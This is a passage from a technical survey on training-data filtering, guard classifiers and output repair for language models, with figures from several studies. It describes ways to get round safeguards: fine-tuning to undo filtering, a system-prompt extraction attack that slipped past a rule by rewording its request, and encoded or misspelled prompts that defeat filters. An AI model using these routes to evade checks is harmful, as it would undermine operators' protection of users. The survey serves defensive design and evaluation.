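A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A downloaded model that can search the web would have the same advantage.

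Models with both filtering and circuit breaking often failed to answer questions about dangerous material even when the answer was in the prompt, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes dangerous text, wherever the text comes from. These models also resisted two other attacks better than models with filtering alone. One attack put 16 solved example questions in the prompt, and the other altered the model's activations directly.

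The combination, like every other defence in the study, failed when the team fine-tuned a model and then gave it the abstract. This failure is probably less serious than it sounds because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who has found the right paper can read it without a model. A model could still help by explaining the paper or connecting it with others, which the questions didn't test.

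The team also had Claude rewrite the biology papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the final training stage, hoping that the model would learn the errors and be harder to correct. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and on some tests the models answered the dangerous questions better than before. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

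### Removing tokens instead of documents

A dangerous passage may be one sentence in an otherwise harmless document. A filter that works on whole documents must either discard the harmless text too or keep the dangerous sentence. Even scattered sentences can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) flag individual tokens for filtering. In the milder version of their method, the model still reads the flagged tokens, but training leaves them out of the loss, as Goldfish loss does for Apertus. The stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much dangerous ability, Rathi and Radford removed medical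 knowledge as a substitute and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

For the same loss in medical performance, removing tokens harmed performance in biology less than removing documents did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with the stricter token filter predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the computing power. These ratios make token filtering look better than it is, since it works by preventing the model from learning to predict medical tokens. The exam results are fairer evidence. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

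Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. At the largest size, undoing the stricter token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than *Deep Ignorance* found over circuit breaking.

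### Later tests of durability

Two later studies found that recovery took little fine-tuning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as the target and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters. A document filter removed the fifth of the data with the most medical content. The largest filtered model then needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This amount was about the same at every model size tested, so larger models were no harder to retrain.

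Their own method adds suppression to the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents, changing the weights so that this text becomes less likely. In the largest model, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, compared with 230,000 for token filtering. Suppression hardly affected the model's predictions of general text, but it hurt its answers on biology somewhat more than filtering did.

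Two million tokens is still far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the numbers aren't comparable. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and a different subject. They also measured how well a model predicts papers, and a model may learn to do that faster than it learns to answer questions about them.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting other proteins, and the gap grew with model size. However, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability and cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

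Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to undo filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford found that they needed less. This may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. It is therefore unclear whether filtering will become easier or harder to undo as open models grow.

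The original result is also in doubt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found in short tests on the published *Deep Ignorance* models that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse.

These results suggest that filtering is a useful obstacle to people who lack the removed texts or the skill to fine-tune a model, but weak protection against someone who has both. A developer who relies on it should ask how easily an outsider could collect the removed material, since a lack of computing power will rarely stop them.

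### The case for keeping toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how language models come to write toxic text, found that further training on cleaner text made a model less toxic when it wrote without a prompt, but that prompts could still lead it to produce toxic output. It also warned that crude filters, such as lists of swear words, can introduce biases.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model that has seen toxic text is easier to steer away from it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small fully open model, on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic and scored their answers from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

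| Treatment after the main training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering here means shifting some of the model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan. But weak steering of that model gave a better score than strong steering of the model trained without 4chan data, and it harmed prediction less, so the advantage of including 4chan data is real. The benefit began to shrink once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data.

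Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. If each concept i corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the space of activations, they define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

A value near 0 means steering along vᵢ affects little else, while a value near 1 means it also changes some other concept. In a toy model, a concept became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it. The team didn't measure E in Olmo-1B, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the model's activations more accurately when its training data included 4chan.

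The objection is weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the steering, and without it the model trained on 4chan is the more toxic of the two. Training on preferred answers changes the weights and also worked better on that model, but further fine-tuning could undo it.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the objection applies to propensities, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise knowledge. A model needs no particular fact to be rude, but it can't explain a laboratory method it has never encountered. To test this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and examples in the prompt misled it much more easily. These results fit the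 suggestion, though the models were small.

The way training data is filtered can affect how well a model learns when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with the stricter token filter refused held-out health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The model with document filtering refused harmless general questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. However, their filtered models distinguished poorly between branches of medicine, so a developer who wants to allow some medical questions and refuse others may need to keep more medical text in the training data.

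A developer can therefore filter weapons-related biology strictly and still keep some toxic text, as long as it tests the effect on the finished model. Li and colleagues don't offer 10% as a general rule, and their models were too small to establish how much toxic text a large model should be trained on.

### Harmful data that passes the screen

Some dangerous text gets through because the classifier makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding even a small number of random errors to its labels made filtering much less effective. Lowering the cut-off helps, but it also removes more harmless text, so the model needs more training to compensate. Rathi and Radford also suspect that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through.

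Even a perfectly accurate classifier could also miss harmful text, because it flags text *about* a dangerous subject, while a model might learn the relevant skills from text about something else. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each training token contributed to a particular ability. In one experiment, its developers trained the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on biology text, then repeated the training without the 10% of tokens that the software rated most influential. The model's error on the biosecurity test rose 21 times as much as when they removed a random 10%. Most of the text came from papers already known to be relevant, so the experiment doesn't show that the software can find influential passages in ordinary web text, where a developer would need it most.

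Training data can also cause harm without containing dangerous knowledge. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke et al., November 2026) found that adding clean data to poisoned data can make the result worse. Developers can't detect an effect that depends on the mixture by checking documents one at a time, so they also have to test the trained model.

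## Building an output filter from rules and classifiers

A model trained on carefully screened data can still write harmful text, so a developer who runs a service also needs to check its answers. An output filter needs a point that every answer passes through and a way to tell harmful text from harmless text. PLLuM's Guard uses fixed rules for text that someone can list in advance and trained classifiers for text whose harm lies in its meaning.

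### How Guard routes a message

Kocoń and colleagues built Guard on Guardrails AI, an open-source framework with a public library of several hundred checks, called validators. A validator takes a text and returns a pass or fail. Almost any Python function or Hugging Face model can serve as a validator, so a town hall could add its own rule without changing the language model.

Because Guard has separate paths for prompts and answers, it can, for example, label a question about poisoning a dog as harmful and the refusal that follows as harmless. The disadvantage is that a classifier that receives only the answer has no basis for flagging one that is harmful only in context, such as "Two spoonfuls should be enough".

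A similar problem arises when Guard streams an answer, releasing each sentence as soon as it passes. The classifiers then judge one sentence at a time, so they may miss dangerous instructions made up of sentences that look harmless separately. Kocoń and colleagues don't report separate scores for streaming.

Guard also detects whether a text is in Polish, English or a mixture, and sends it to the matching validators. It needs this step because its own classifiers were trained on Polish data. The paper doesn't name the classifiers that handle English or explain what happens to a request in another Slavic language, although the consortium trained its models on several of them. A user who wants a harmful answer can choose the language that the filter handles worst, so weak filtering in one language undermines the whole filter.

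### Rules for text that can be listed

Guard's rule engine blocks slurs, patterns typical of personal data, known jailbreak phrases (wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training) and other banned expressions. Rules are fast and always produce the same result for the same text. When a rule blocks something by mistake, staff can find the rule and correct it.

Polish national identification numbers are well suited to rules. They have eleven digits, and the last is calculated from the others, so a rule can find them and discard most other strings of eleven digits. Words are harder to match with rules. Polish nouns change their endings with grammatical case, so a list has to cover every form of a slur. A user can also write "bom6" instead of "bomb". And a rule can't distinguish an insult from a resident's complaint that quotes the insult.

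An experiment from April 2026 seems to show that output rules can be perfect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see. A second AI system then tried to extract the secrets, sending ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds and developing the most successful ones further. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

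The team tested all its other defences together, with and without the output filter. Adding the filter reduced the number of attacks that leaked something from 23 in 5,000 to none. The filter alone also stopped every attack in three runs of 5,000.

However, the filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of the system prompt, and the team measured leaks in almost the same way, so a score of zero was nearly guaranteed. The team's scoring program searched answers for the secrets, the chatbot's name and any run of seven or more words from the prompt. If the chatbot had spelled out the token letter by letter, the filter would have let the answer through and the scoring program wouldn't have counted it as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss paraphrased and encoded text.

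The 23 leaks were also minor. Each secret in an answer added 0.30 to its severity score, and no answer in this test scored above 0.10, so none contained a secret. Without the filter, the chatbot revealed only its name or a few phrases, and with the filter it revealed nothing. The filter would have mattered more with weaker defences around it, since each of the other defences eventually leaked secrets when tested alone.

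One of those was a check on prompts that combined pattern rules with a language model acting as a classifier. It failed after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defence the team added. In one exchange, it blocked the attacking system's request for the "system prompt" but not its request for "prompt instructions". Even a developer with only three secrets to protect can't list every way to ask for them. Guard's jailbreak phrases are probably its least reliable rules for the same reason. The perfect result also doesn't carry over to threats or instructions for making poison, because they have no fixed wording for a rule to match.

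### Guard's three classifiers

Guard uses three classifiers to assess a text's meaning, all built on HerBERT, a Polish encoder. An encoder converts text into numbers that represent its content but doesn't write text. A final layer turns those numbers into a probability that the text is, for example, erotic.

Kocoń and colleagues trained each classifier as an adapter, a small set of extra layers inside HerBERT. Training changes only the adapter's weights, so Guard can keep one copy of HerBERT in memory and add three adapters instead of running three complete models.

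| Classifier | Training texts (neutral / unsafe) | Test texts (neutral / unsafe) | Precision | Recall | Printed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 341,714 / 341,550 | 3,441 / 3,461 | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.923 |
| Erotic content | 17,504 / 6,025 | 903 / 336 | 0.880 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Verbal aggression | 18,693 / 6,664 | 1,702 / 544 | 0.640 | 0.680 | 0.760 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number:

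F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the aggression classifier, this gives 2 × 0.64 × 0.68 / (0.64 + 0.68) = 0.66, but the paper prints 0.76. The printed figure can't be right for these values, because F1 always lies between precision and recall. The precision and recall are probably correct, because on this test set they imply an accuracy of 83%, close to the 84% the paper reports. The 0.76 may be an average of the F1 scores for aggressive and neutral texts, which would be about 0.77. The paper also has a smaller error in its total for the harmful-content data, which is 1,000 lower than the sum of its parts.

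The aggression classifier thus misses about a third of aggressive texts and flags about 12% of neutral ones. The harmful-content classifier is much better but still flags about 9% of neutral test texts. Since any of the three can flag an answer, their false alarms add up. False-alarm rates may be lower on everyday requests if the team chose difficult neutral texts for the tests, but the paper doesn't describe how the team chose them.

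Aggression seems to be harder to recognise than erotic content. The erotic-content classifier had slightly less data and did far better, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the poor result on aggression. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, found the same pattern in another family of Polish classifiers, where the smaller model had an F1 of 0.63 for hate and aggression, compared with 0.89 for both sexual content and self-harm. The same sentence can be a threat or a joke between friends, and people often disagree about which it is.

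### Categories and labels

Before training a classifier, a developer has to list the categories of content that count as harmful, called a taxonomy. Guard's taxonomy is very short, and "harmful" covers most of it. Bielik Guard has five categories: hate and aggression, vulgar language, sexual content, crime, and self-harm. Separate categories let a service answer a suicidal message with a helpline number and refuse a request for drug recipes. Wróbel and colleagues left out disinformation because judging it requires facts that change. They also left out jailbreaks, partly because a short text often lacks the context needed to judge them.

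Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) at NASK, in *PL-Guard*, collected more than 7,000 Polish prompts and answers, most of them answers from Llama, Mistral and PLLuM models. They labelled the texts using the 14 categories of Meta's Llama Guard, which range from violent crime to election manipulation. Llama Guard assigned the first labels, and human annotators then corrected them. Three annotators checked the first 100 texts, with an agreement score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. After that, one person checked each text. Labels suggested by a model save time, but they can also influence annotators and inflate their agreement.

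Wróbel and colleagues treated disagreement as useful information. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with several people rating each one. If 66% of the raters considered a text hateful, the team trained the classifier towards 0.66 instead of rounding up to 1. For a text with rating share y and predicted probability p, training minimises this loss:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when p equals y, so the classifier learns to estimate what share of people would object to a text. The developer can then decide how large that share must be before the filter acts.

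### Choosing a threshold

That decision is the classifier's threshold, the score above which it flags a text. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, letting it through has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of missing a harmful text. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. If both are equally bad, it should be 0.5. This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, which they often aren't for texts unlike the training data.

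The change from version 1.0 to version 1.1 of Bielik Guard is a real example. The first version overreacted to anything related to crime, so the team recalibrated the threshold for that category. It tried both versions of the smaller model on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users of language models. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of prompts:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
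|---|---|---|
| Flagged prompts | 110 | 85 |
| Correctly flagged | 74 | 66 |
| False alarms | 36 | 19 |
| Precision | 67% | 78% |

The new version raised 17 fewer false alarms but missed eight more harmful prompts. That is an improvement only if a miss is at most about twice as bad as a false alarm (17 / 8 ≈ 2.1). That seems reasonable for swearing, but the change concerned crime. On a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, recall fell from 70% to 56%.

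Wróbel and colleagues defend the change by arguing that too many false alarms make people lose trust in a filter and turn it off. This argument is strong when applied to open models, because anyone running one can turn off its filter. But a developer could keep a low threshold for crime and a higher one for vulgar language, since Bielik Guard gives a separate score for each category.

Some guard models have a less obvious threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, so the developer has to decide how to treat the controversial ones. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, measured the effect of this choice on a large set of English texts. When they counted controversial texts as unsafe, Qwen3Guard had a recall of 84% and a precision of 69%. When they counted them as safe, recall fell to 47% and precision rose to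 89%. The change moved Qwen3Guard from first to tenth place for recall among 14 guard models, so a guard model's ranking depends partly on its default threshold.

### Small Polish encoders and larger models

Most well-known guard models are language models with billions of parameters that write out their verdict. The base version of HerBERT has 124 million, so it is much cheaper to run on every message. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained this version and two 8-billion-parameter models on their Polish data and on two larger datasets translated from English. They tested them on 900 texts, then on the same texts with up to 20 typing errors, missing accents or similar changes in each. The scores below are averages of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts:

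| Model | Parameters | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on the team's own data only | 124 million | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, trained on all the data | 124 million | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| Llama Guard 3, retrained on all the data | 8 billion | 0.938 | 0.814 |
| Llama-PLLuM, trained on all the data | 8 billion | 0.929 | 0.748 |
| Llama Guard 3, as Meta released it | 8 billion | 0.840 | 0.753 |

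After training on the same data, the small encoder was as good as the large models on clean text and much better on altered text. Translated examples helped all three models on clean text but made HerBERT less resistant to typing errors.

HerBERT did worse on an English translation of the test. Its best version scored 0.81, and the version trained on the most data scored only 0.64. The best Llama Guard version scored 0.83. A developer who uses a Polish encoder therefore needs language routing like Guard's, with a good classifier for English text.

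The test also flatters HerBERT. Its texts came from the same collection as part of the training data, and 700 of the 900 were unsafe. Wróbel and colleagues included the published version, HerBERT-PL-Guard, in their test on 3,000 real prompts. For each model, annotators judged the flagged prompts by that model's own taxonomy:

| Model | Parameters | Flagged prompts | Correctly flagged | Precision |
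|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 124 million | 85 | 66 | 78% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B, version 1.1 | 443 million | 89 | 67 | 75% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 124 million | 206 | 65 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 323 | 44 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 581 | 66 | 11% |

More than two-thirds of HerBERT-PL-Guard's alarms were false, even though it scored well on its own test, where most texts were harmful.

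Bielik Guard's precision is impressive, but it had advantages in this comparison. Its training data included prompts from Polish users, its developers ran the comparison, and Meta didn't list Polish among the languages Llama Guard 3 supports. The annotators also read only prompts that at least one model had flagged, so nobody knows how many harmful prompts all the models missed. The results are good evidence that Bielik Guard would annoy fewer users than the other models, but not that it would protect users better.

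### Benchmarks of open guard models

Harsh and colleagues ran 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts. The larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen3Guard (4 billion parameters) had the highest recall, while Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) caught only 33% of unsafe texts and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) caught 25%. The team's own correlation between size and recall is slightly positive (0.21) and too weak to distinguish from chance, though they describe the relation between size and performance as inverse.

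Small encoders did well only on the kinds of harm they were trained to detect. EthicalEye, with 270 million parameters, caught 92% of profanity but only 19% of violent content. Size therefore seems to matter less than whether a model's training matches its task, as the Polish results also suggest.

Recall is very low partly because the labels and the guard models define unsafe text differently. Most of the texts, including all the safe ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence fragments from the web, and their labels came from a program that scores toxicity. Llama Guard caught only 12% of the profanity, but Meta's 14 categories don't include swearing, so the model can't be expected to flag it.

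In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on material closer to what a chatbot filter would handle. They started with 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Four models wrote answers, along with the reasoning that came before them. Two of the four were altered versions that no longer refused harmful requests. Three other language models labelled each prompt, reasoning text and answer, and the majority decided. The table gives F1 scores for six of the guard models:

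| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 67% | 51% | 63% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 9 billion | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 87% | 80% | 81% |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 8 billion | 88% | 76% | 84% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 8 billion | 88% | 84% | 86% |
| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2 | 8 billion | 91% | 83% | 84% |

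Averaged over all 18 models, F1 was 76% for prompts, 71% for final answers and 66% for reasoning. A service that shows users the model's reasoning has to filter the reasoning too. In one case, a model's reasoning described ways to hide mace from airport security before the model refused to explain how in its final answer.

Two of the best models missed unsafe text and flagged safe text at similar rates. PolyGuard missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard missed 10.6% of unsafe final answers and flagged 14.8% of safe ones. For reasoning, its rates were 13.7% and 15.8%. Most of the other models made clearly more of one error than the other. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 mainly flagged safe text, while Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and several others mainly missed unsafe text.

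ShieldGemma did the opposite in the test by Harsh and colleagues, where its 2-billion-parameter version had the highest precision but missed 55% of unsafe texts. A published error rate is a poor guide to how a guard model will behave on different texts, so a developer needs to test the model on prompts and answers from their own service.

Size helped more in *TRACE*, at least within some model families. The large version of YuFeng-XGuard was no better on prompts than the version with 0.6 billion parameters, but its F1 on final answers was 4.5 points higher. The large version of PolyGuard scored 8 points higher than the small one on prompts and 15 points higher on answers. A small classifier may therefore be good enough for prompts, while answers could justify a larger one. These results don't establish whether the same is true for Polish, because the benchmark contains no Polish text and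 no small encoders like HerBERT.

All the models did badly when the prompt was encoded, for example with a simple letter cipher or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. YuFeng-XGuard's F1 on final answers fell from 86% to 35%. Replacing rules with classifiers therefore doesn't solve this problem. A filter could decode common formats before checking a message, but users can always invent new ones.

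### How the open guard models differ

Llama Guard classifies a text as safe or unsafe under a list of harm categories in its prompt. Meta supplies a default list, but a developer can use different definitions without retraining the model. Wróbel and colleagues point out that encoders with a fixed set of outputs, such as their own, don't have this option. Google's first ShieldGemma models cover only a few types of harm. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* describes a second version, which checks images against a developer's description of what they must not contain and outputs yes or no. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* warns that this version is "highly sensitive" to the wording of that description.

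IBM designed Granite Guardian to judge one criterion at a time, either a built-in one such as violence or one the developer writes. It can also check whether its source documents support an answer, and whether a model has called an outside tool correctly. The first check could help with a town hall assistant that answers from official documents, since an answer with a wrong deadline can harm a resident even if it contains nothing offensive. However, IBM trained and tested version 3.3 only on English.

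The newer version 4.1 handles complicated criteria much better. Ollama (2026), which distributes the model, lists a score of 0.84, up from 0.46, on a test with several conditions at once. On ordinary safety tests, F1 fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, so a developer who only needs to catch common harms has little reason to switch.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy the developer has written, reasons about whether the text breaks it, and gives a verdict. It has no default taxonomy, and the developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing power.

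YuFeng-XGuard also generates explanations for its verdicts, but they aren't yet precise enough to show which passage is at fault. Wu and colleagues compared explanations from three models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, with the passages that justified the correct label, and found less than 15% overlap for all three. Such low overlap is a problem if the filter is meant to have one bad sentence rewritten instead of discarding the whole answer.

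### Combining cheap and expensive checks

A developer can also check messages in two stages, as *Deep Ignorance* did with training documents. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small classifiers with high recall, then has a reasoning model examine only what they flag.

In a hypothetical example, the first classifier catches 95% of harmful texts and flags a tenth of all texts. A reasoning model then confirms 90% of the harmful texts it receives. Together they catch 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of harmful texts, and the reasoning model, which needs more compute, reads only a tenth of all texts. The combined recall can't exceed the first classifier's recall, so the first classifier's threshold should be low.

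For a Polish service, the natural first check would be a small encoder, alongside rules that catch identification numbers and other fixed strings. Bielik Guard's current default threshold favours precision, so it may be too high for a first check. HerBERT-PL-Guard flags more, but its licence restricts commercial use. A company that uses PLLuM's Apache-licensed models in a product may therefore still have to find or train a different filter.

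## Correcting a flagged answer

When a filter flags an answer, the service can block it, redact the offending part, or have a model rewrite it. Blocking is safest, but it loses any useful text. Redaction keeps the rest of the answer and suits details that a program can remove cleanly, such as a telephone number. Rewriting can fix problems that redaction can't, but it requires another call to a model, and the new version may still be harmful.

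Whether to rewrite a flagged answer or refuse depends partly on the request. If someone asks how to poison a dog, a safe rewrite is little more than a refusal. A complaint letter that contains a threat is worth rewriting, and so is a harmless answer that the filter flagged by mistake. On a real service, mistaken flags may outnumber correct ones, which is probably the best argument for rewriting.

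### PLLuM's repair loop

In Guard's repair loop, the model revises a flagged answer and Guard checks it again before delivery. The loop runs only in what Kocoń and colleagues call synchronous mode, where Guard waits for the complete text. An operator can set Guard to skip the repair and return a preset text instead.

The paper doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets, what happens if the revised answer also fails, or how Guard locates the offending passage. A rule can report where its match begins and ends, but a classifier that scores the whole answer can't, so Guard would have to run it again on each sentence or request a revision without identifying the problem. Kocoń and colleagues also don't report a separate score for repair, so it is unclear how often it works.

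Another weakness is that the model has to correct its own answer. If a user's prompt has tricked it into explaining how to make a poison, the same trick may still work when the model is asked to repair the answer. A developer could send the flagged answer to the model in a new conversation, but the model might then lack the context it needs to keep the answer relevant. Abhishek, Erickson and Bandopadhyay (2025), in *Data and AI governance*, propose withholding a failed answer and generating a new one with extra instructions. This avoids leaving traces of the harmful draft but also discards the draft's good parts.

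### How many unsafe answers get through

Suppose a model writes 1,000 unsafe drafts and the filter has a recall of 92%, close to that of Guard's harmful-content classifier. The filter flags 920 drafts and misses 80. If the service blocks every flagged draft, users still receive the 80 unsafe answers that the filter missed.

Now suppose the service repairs flagged drafts and the model fixes 80% of them. That gives 736 safe answers and leaves 184 unsafe ones. If the second check also has a recall of 92%, it misses about 15 of the unsafe ones. Users then receive about 95 unsafe answers instead of 80, but they get 736 usable answers that blocking would have withheld. This assumes that the second check raises no false alarms and that the fixed answers aren't just refusals.

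For N unsafe drafts, a first check with recall r, a repair success rate f and a second check with recall r₂, the number of unsafe answers delivered is

U = N × [(1 − r) + r(1 − f)(1 − r₂)]

The last term is the unsafe answers that repair adds, as a share of the drafts. For each additional unsafe answer, users gain f / [(1 − f)(1 − r₂)] usable ones, which is 50 in this example. Repair is therefore worthwhile if an unsafe answer does less than 50 times as much harm as a usable answer does good. This condition is easy to accept for rude language but not for weapons instructions, so a developer should block some categories and repair others.

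The calculation is sensitive to r₂. A rewrite may remove the words that gave a draft away and leave the dangerous content in place, which makes it harder to detect:

| Recall on repaired text | Unsafe answers missed after repair | Total unsafe answers delivered | Usable answers per additional unsafe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15 | 95 | 50 |
| 70% | 55 | 135 | 13 |
| 50% | 92 | 172 | 8 |
| No second check | 184 | 264 | 4 |

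At a recall of 50%, repair more than doubles the number of unsafe answers compared with blocking. Recall on failed repairs could also be higher than 92%, because the filter will probably flag a draft again if the model returns it almost unchanged. A developer can measure this recall only by having people label a sample of rewritten answers and checking which ones the filter flags.

At the original rates, a second repair attempt on the 169 answers caught by the second check would produce another 135 usable answers and about three more unsafe ones. It would probably do worse, because the model has already failed to fix these drafts. Each attempt could also produce harmful wording that the filter misses.

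### Self-revision or a separate corrector

Self-revision needs no additional model, but a developer can also train a separate model to correct answers. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) built correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They collected questions, original answers and corrections written by GPT-4, Llama 2 and human annotators. They first trained each corrector to copy answers unchanged, then to improve them, and this warm-up improved the final results. A trained corrector needs only the question and the answer, so they could use the same one with 11 different models.

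The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved harmlessness by an average of 23.8%. The paper gives the corrector's average gain in helpfulness as 68.9% in one place and 21.9% in another. The detailed results show that 68.9% is the average for two dialogue tests and 21.9% is the average for two sets of safety prompts. The 21.9% figure is more relevant here.

Models with little safety training gained the most from correction. Alpaca-7B's harmlessness rose by 47% and 71% on the two safety sets, but Llama-2-70B-Chat's rose by only 2% and 4%. Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers also became about 7% less helpful on one of the sets. PLLuM's chat models gave harmful answers to only about 1% of harmful prompts in the consortium's tests, so they would probably gain little too.

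Ji and colleagues also compared their corrector with self-critique, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer:

| Model | Helpfulness, self-critique | Helpfulness, Aligner | Harmlessness, self-critique | Harmlessness, Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +26.6% | +17.5% | +15.3% | +26.9% |
| Alpaca2-7B | +30.1% | +36.6% | +14.4% | +58.9% |
| Beaver-7B | +12.8% | +15.4% | −11.6% | +9.0% |
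| Llama-2-13B-Chat | +15.0% | +17.8% | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner improved harmlessness more than self-critique did for all four models, and self-critique made one of them more harmful. But the wording of the revision prompt matters. With prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model revise its answers according to written principles, Llama-2-13B-Chat improved by 27.4%, more than with Aligner.

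Newer models seem to need a trained corrector less. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes six correctors trained for IBM's Granite models, each for one type of harm, and a router that chooses between them. The correctors did well, but Granite models that were only prompted to correct the answer did about as well. This supports PLLuM's simpler design only weakly, because the judges, which were also language models, compared each correction with the original harmful answer, which is easy to beat. Campbell and colleagues warn that a correction focused on one harm may be less relevant to the question. Their router also picks only one corrector, so an answer that is both obscene and violent may still be violent after correction.

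Campbell and colleagues' main advance is speed. A language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed, but with ordinary adapters, the router and the corrector each have to process the whole conversation again. Campbell's team used adapters that affect only the text after a special marker, so the router and the corrector can both reuse the stored results. In conversations of up to five turns, the wait for the first token grew with the conversation's length with ordinary adapters but stayed constant with these. They have to be trained for a particular model with access to its weights, so they suit open-weight models.

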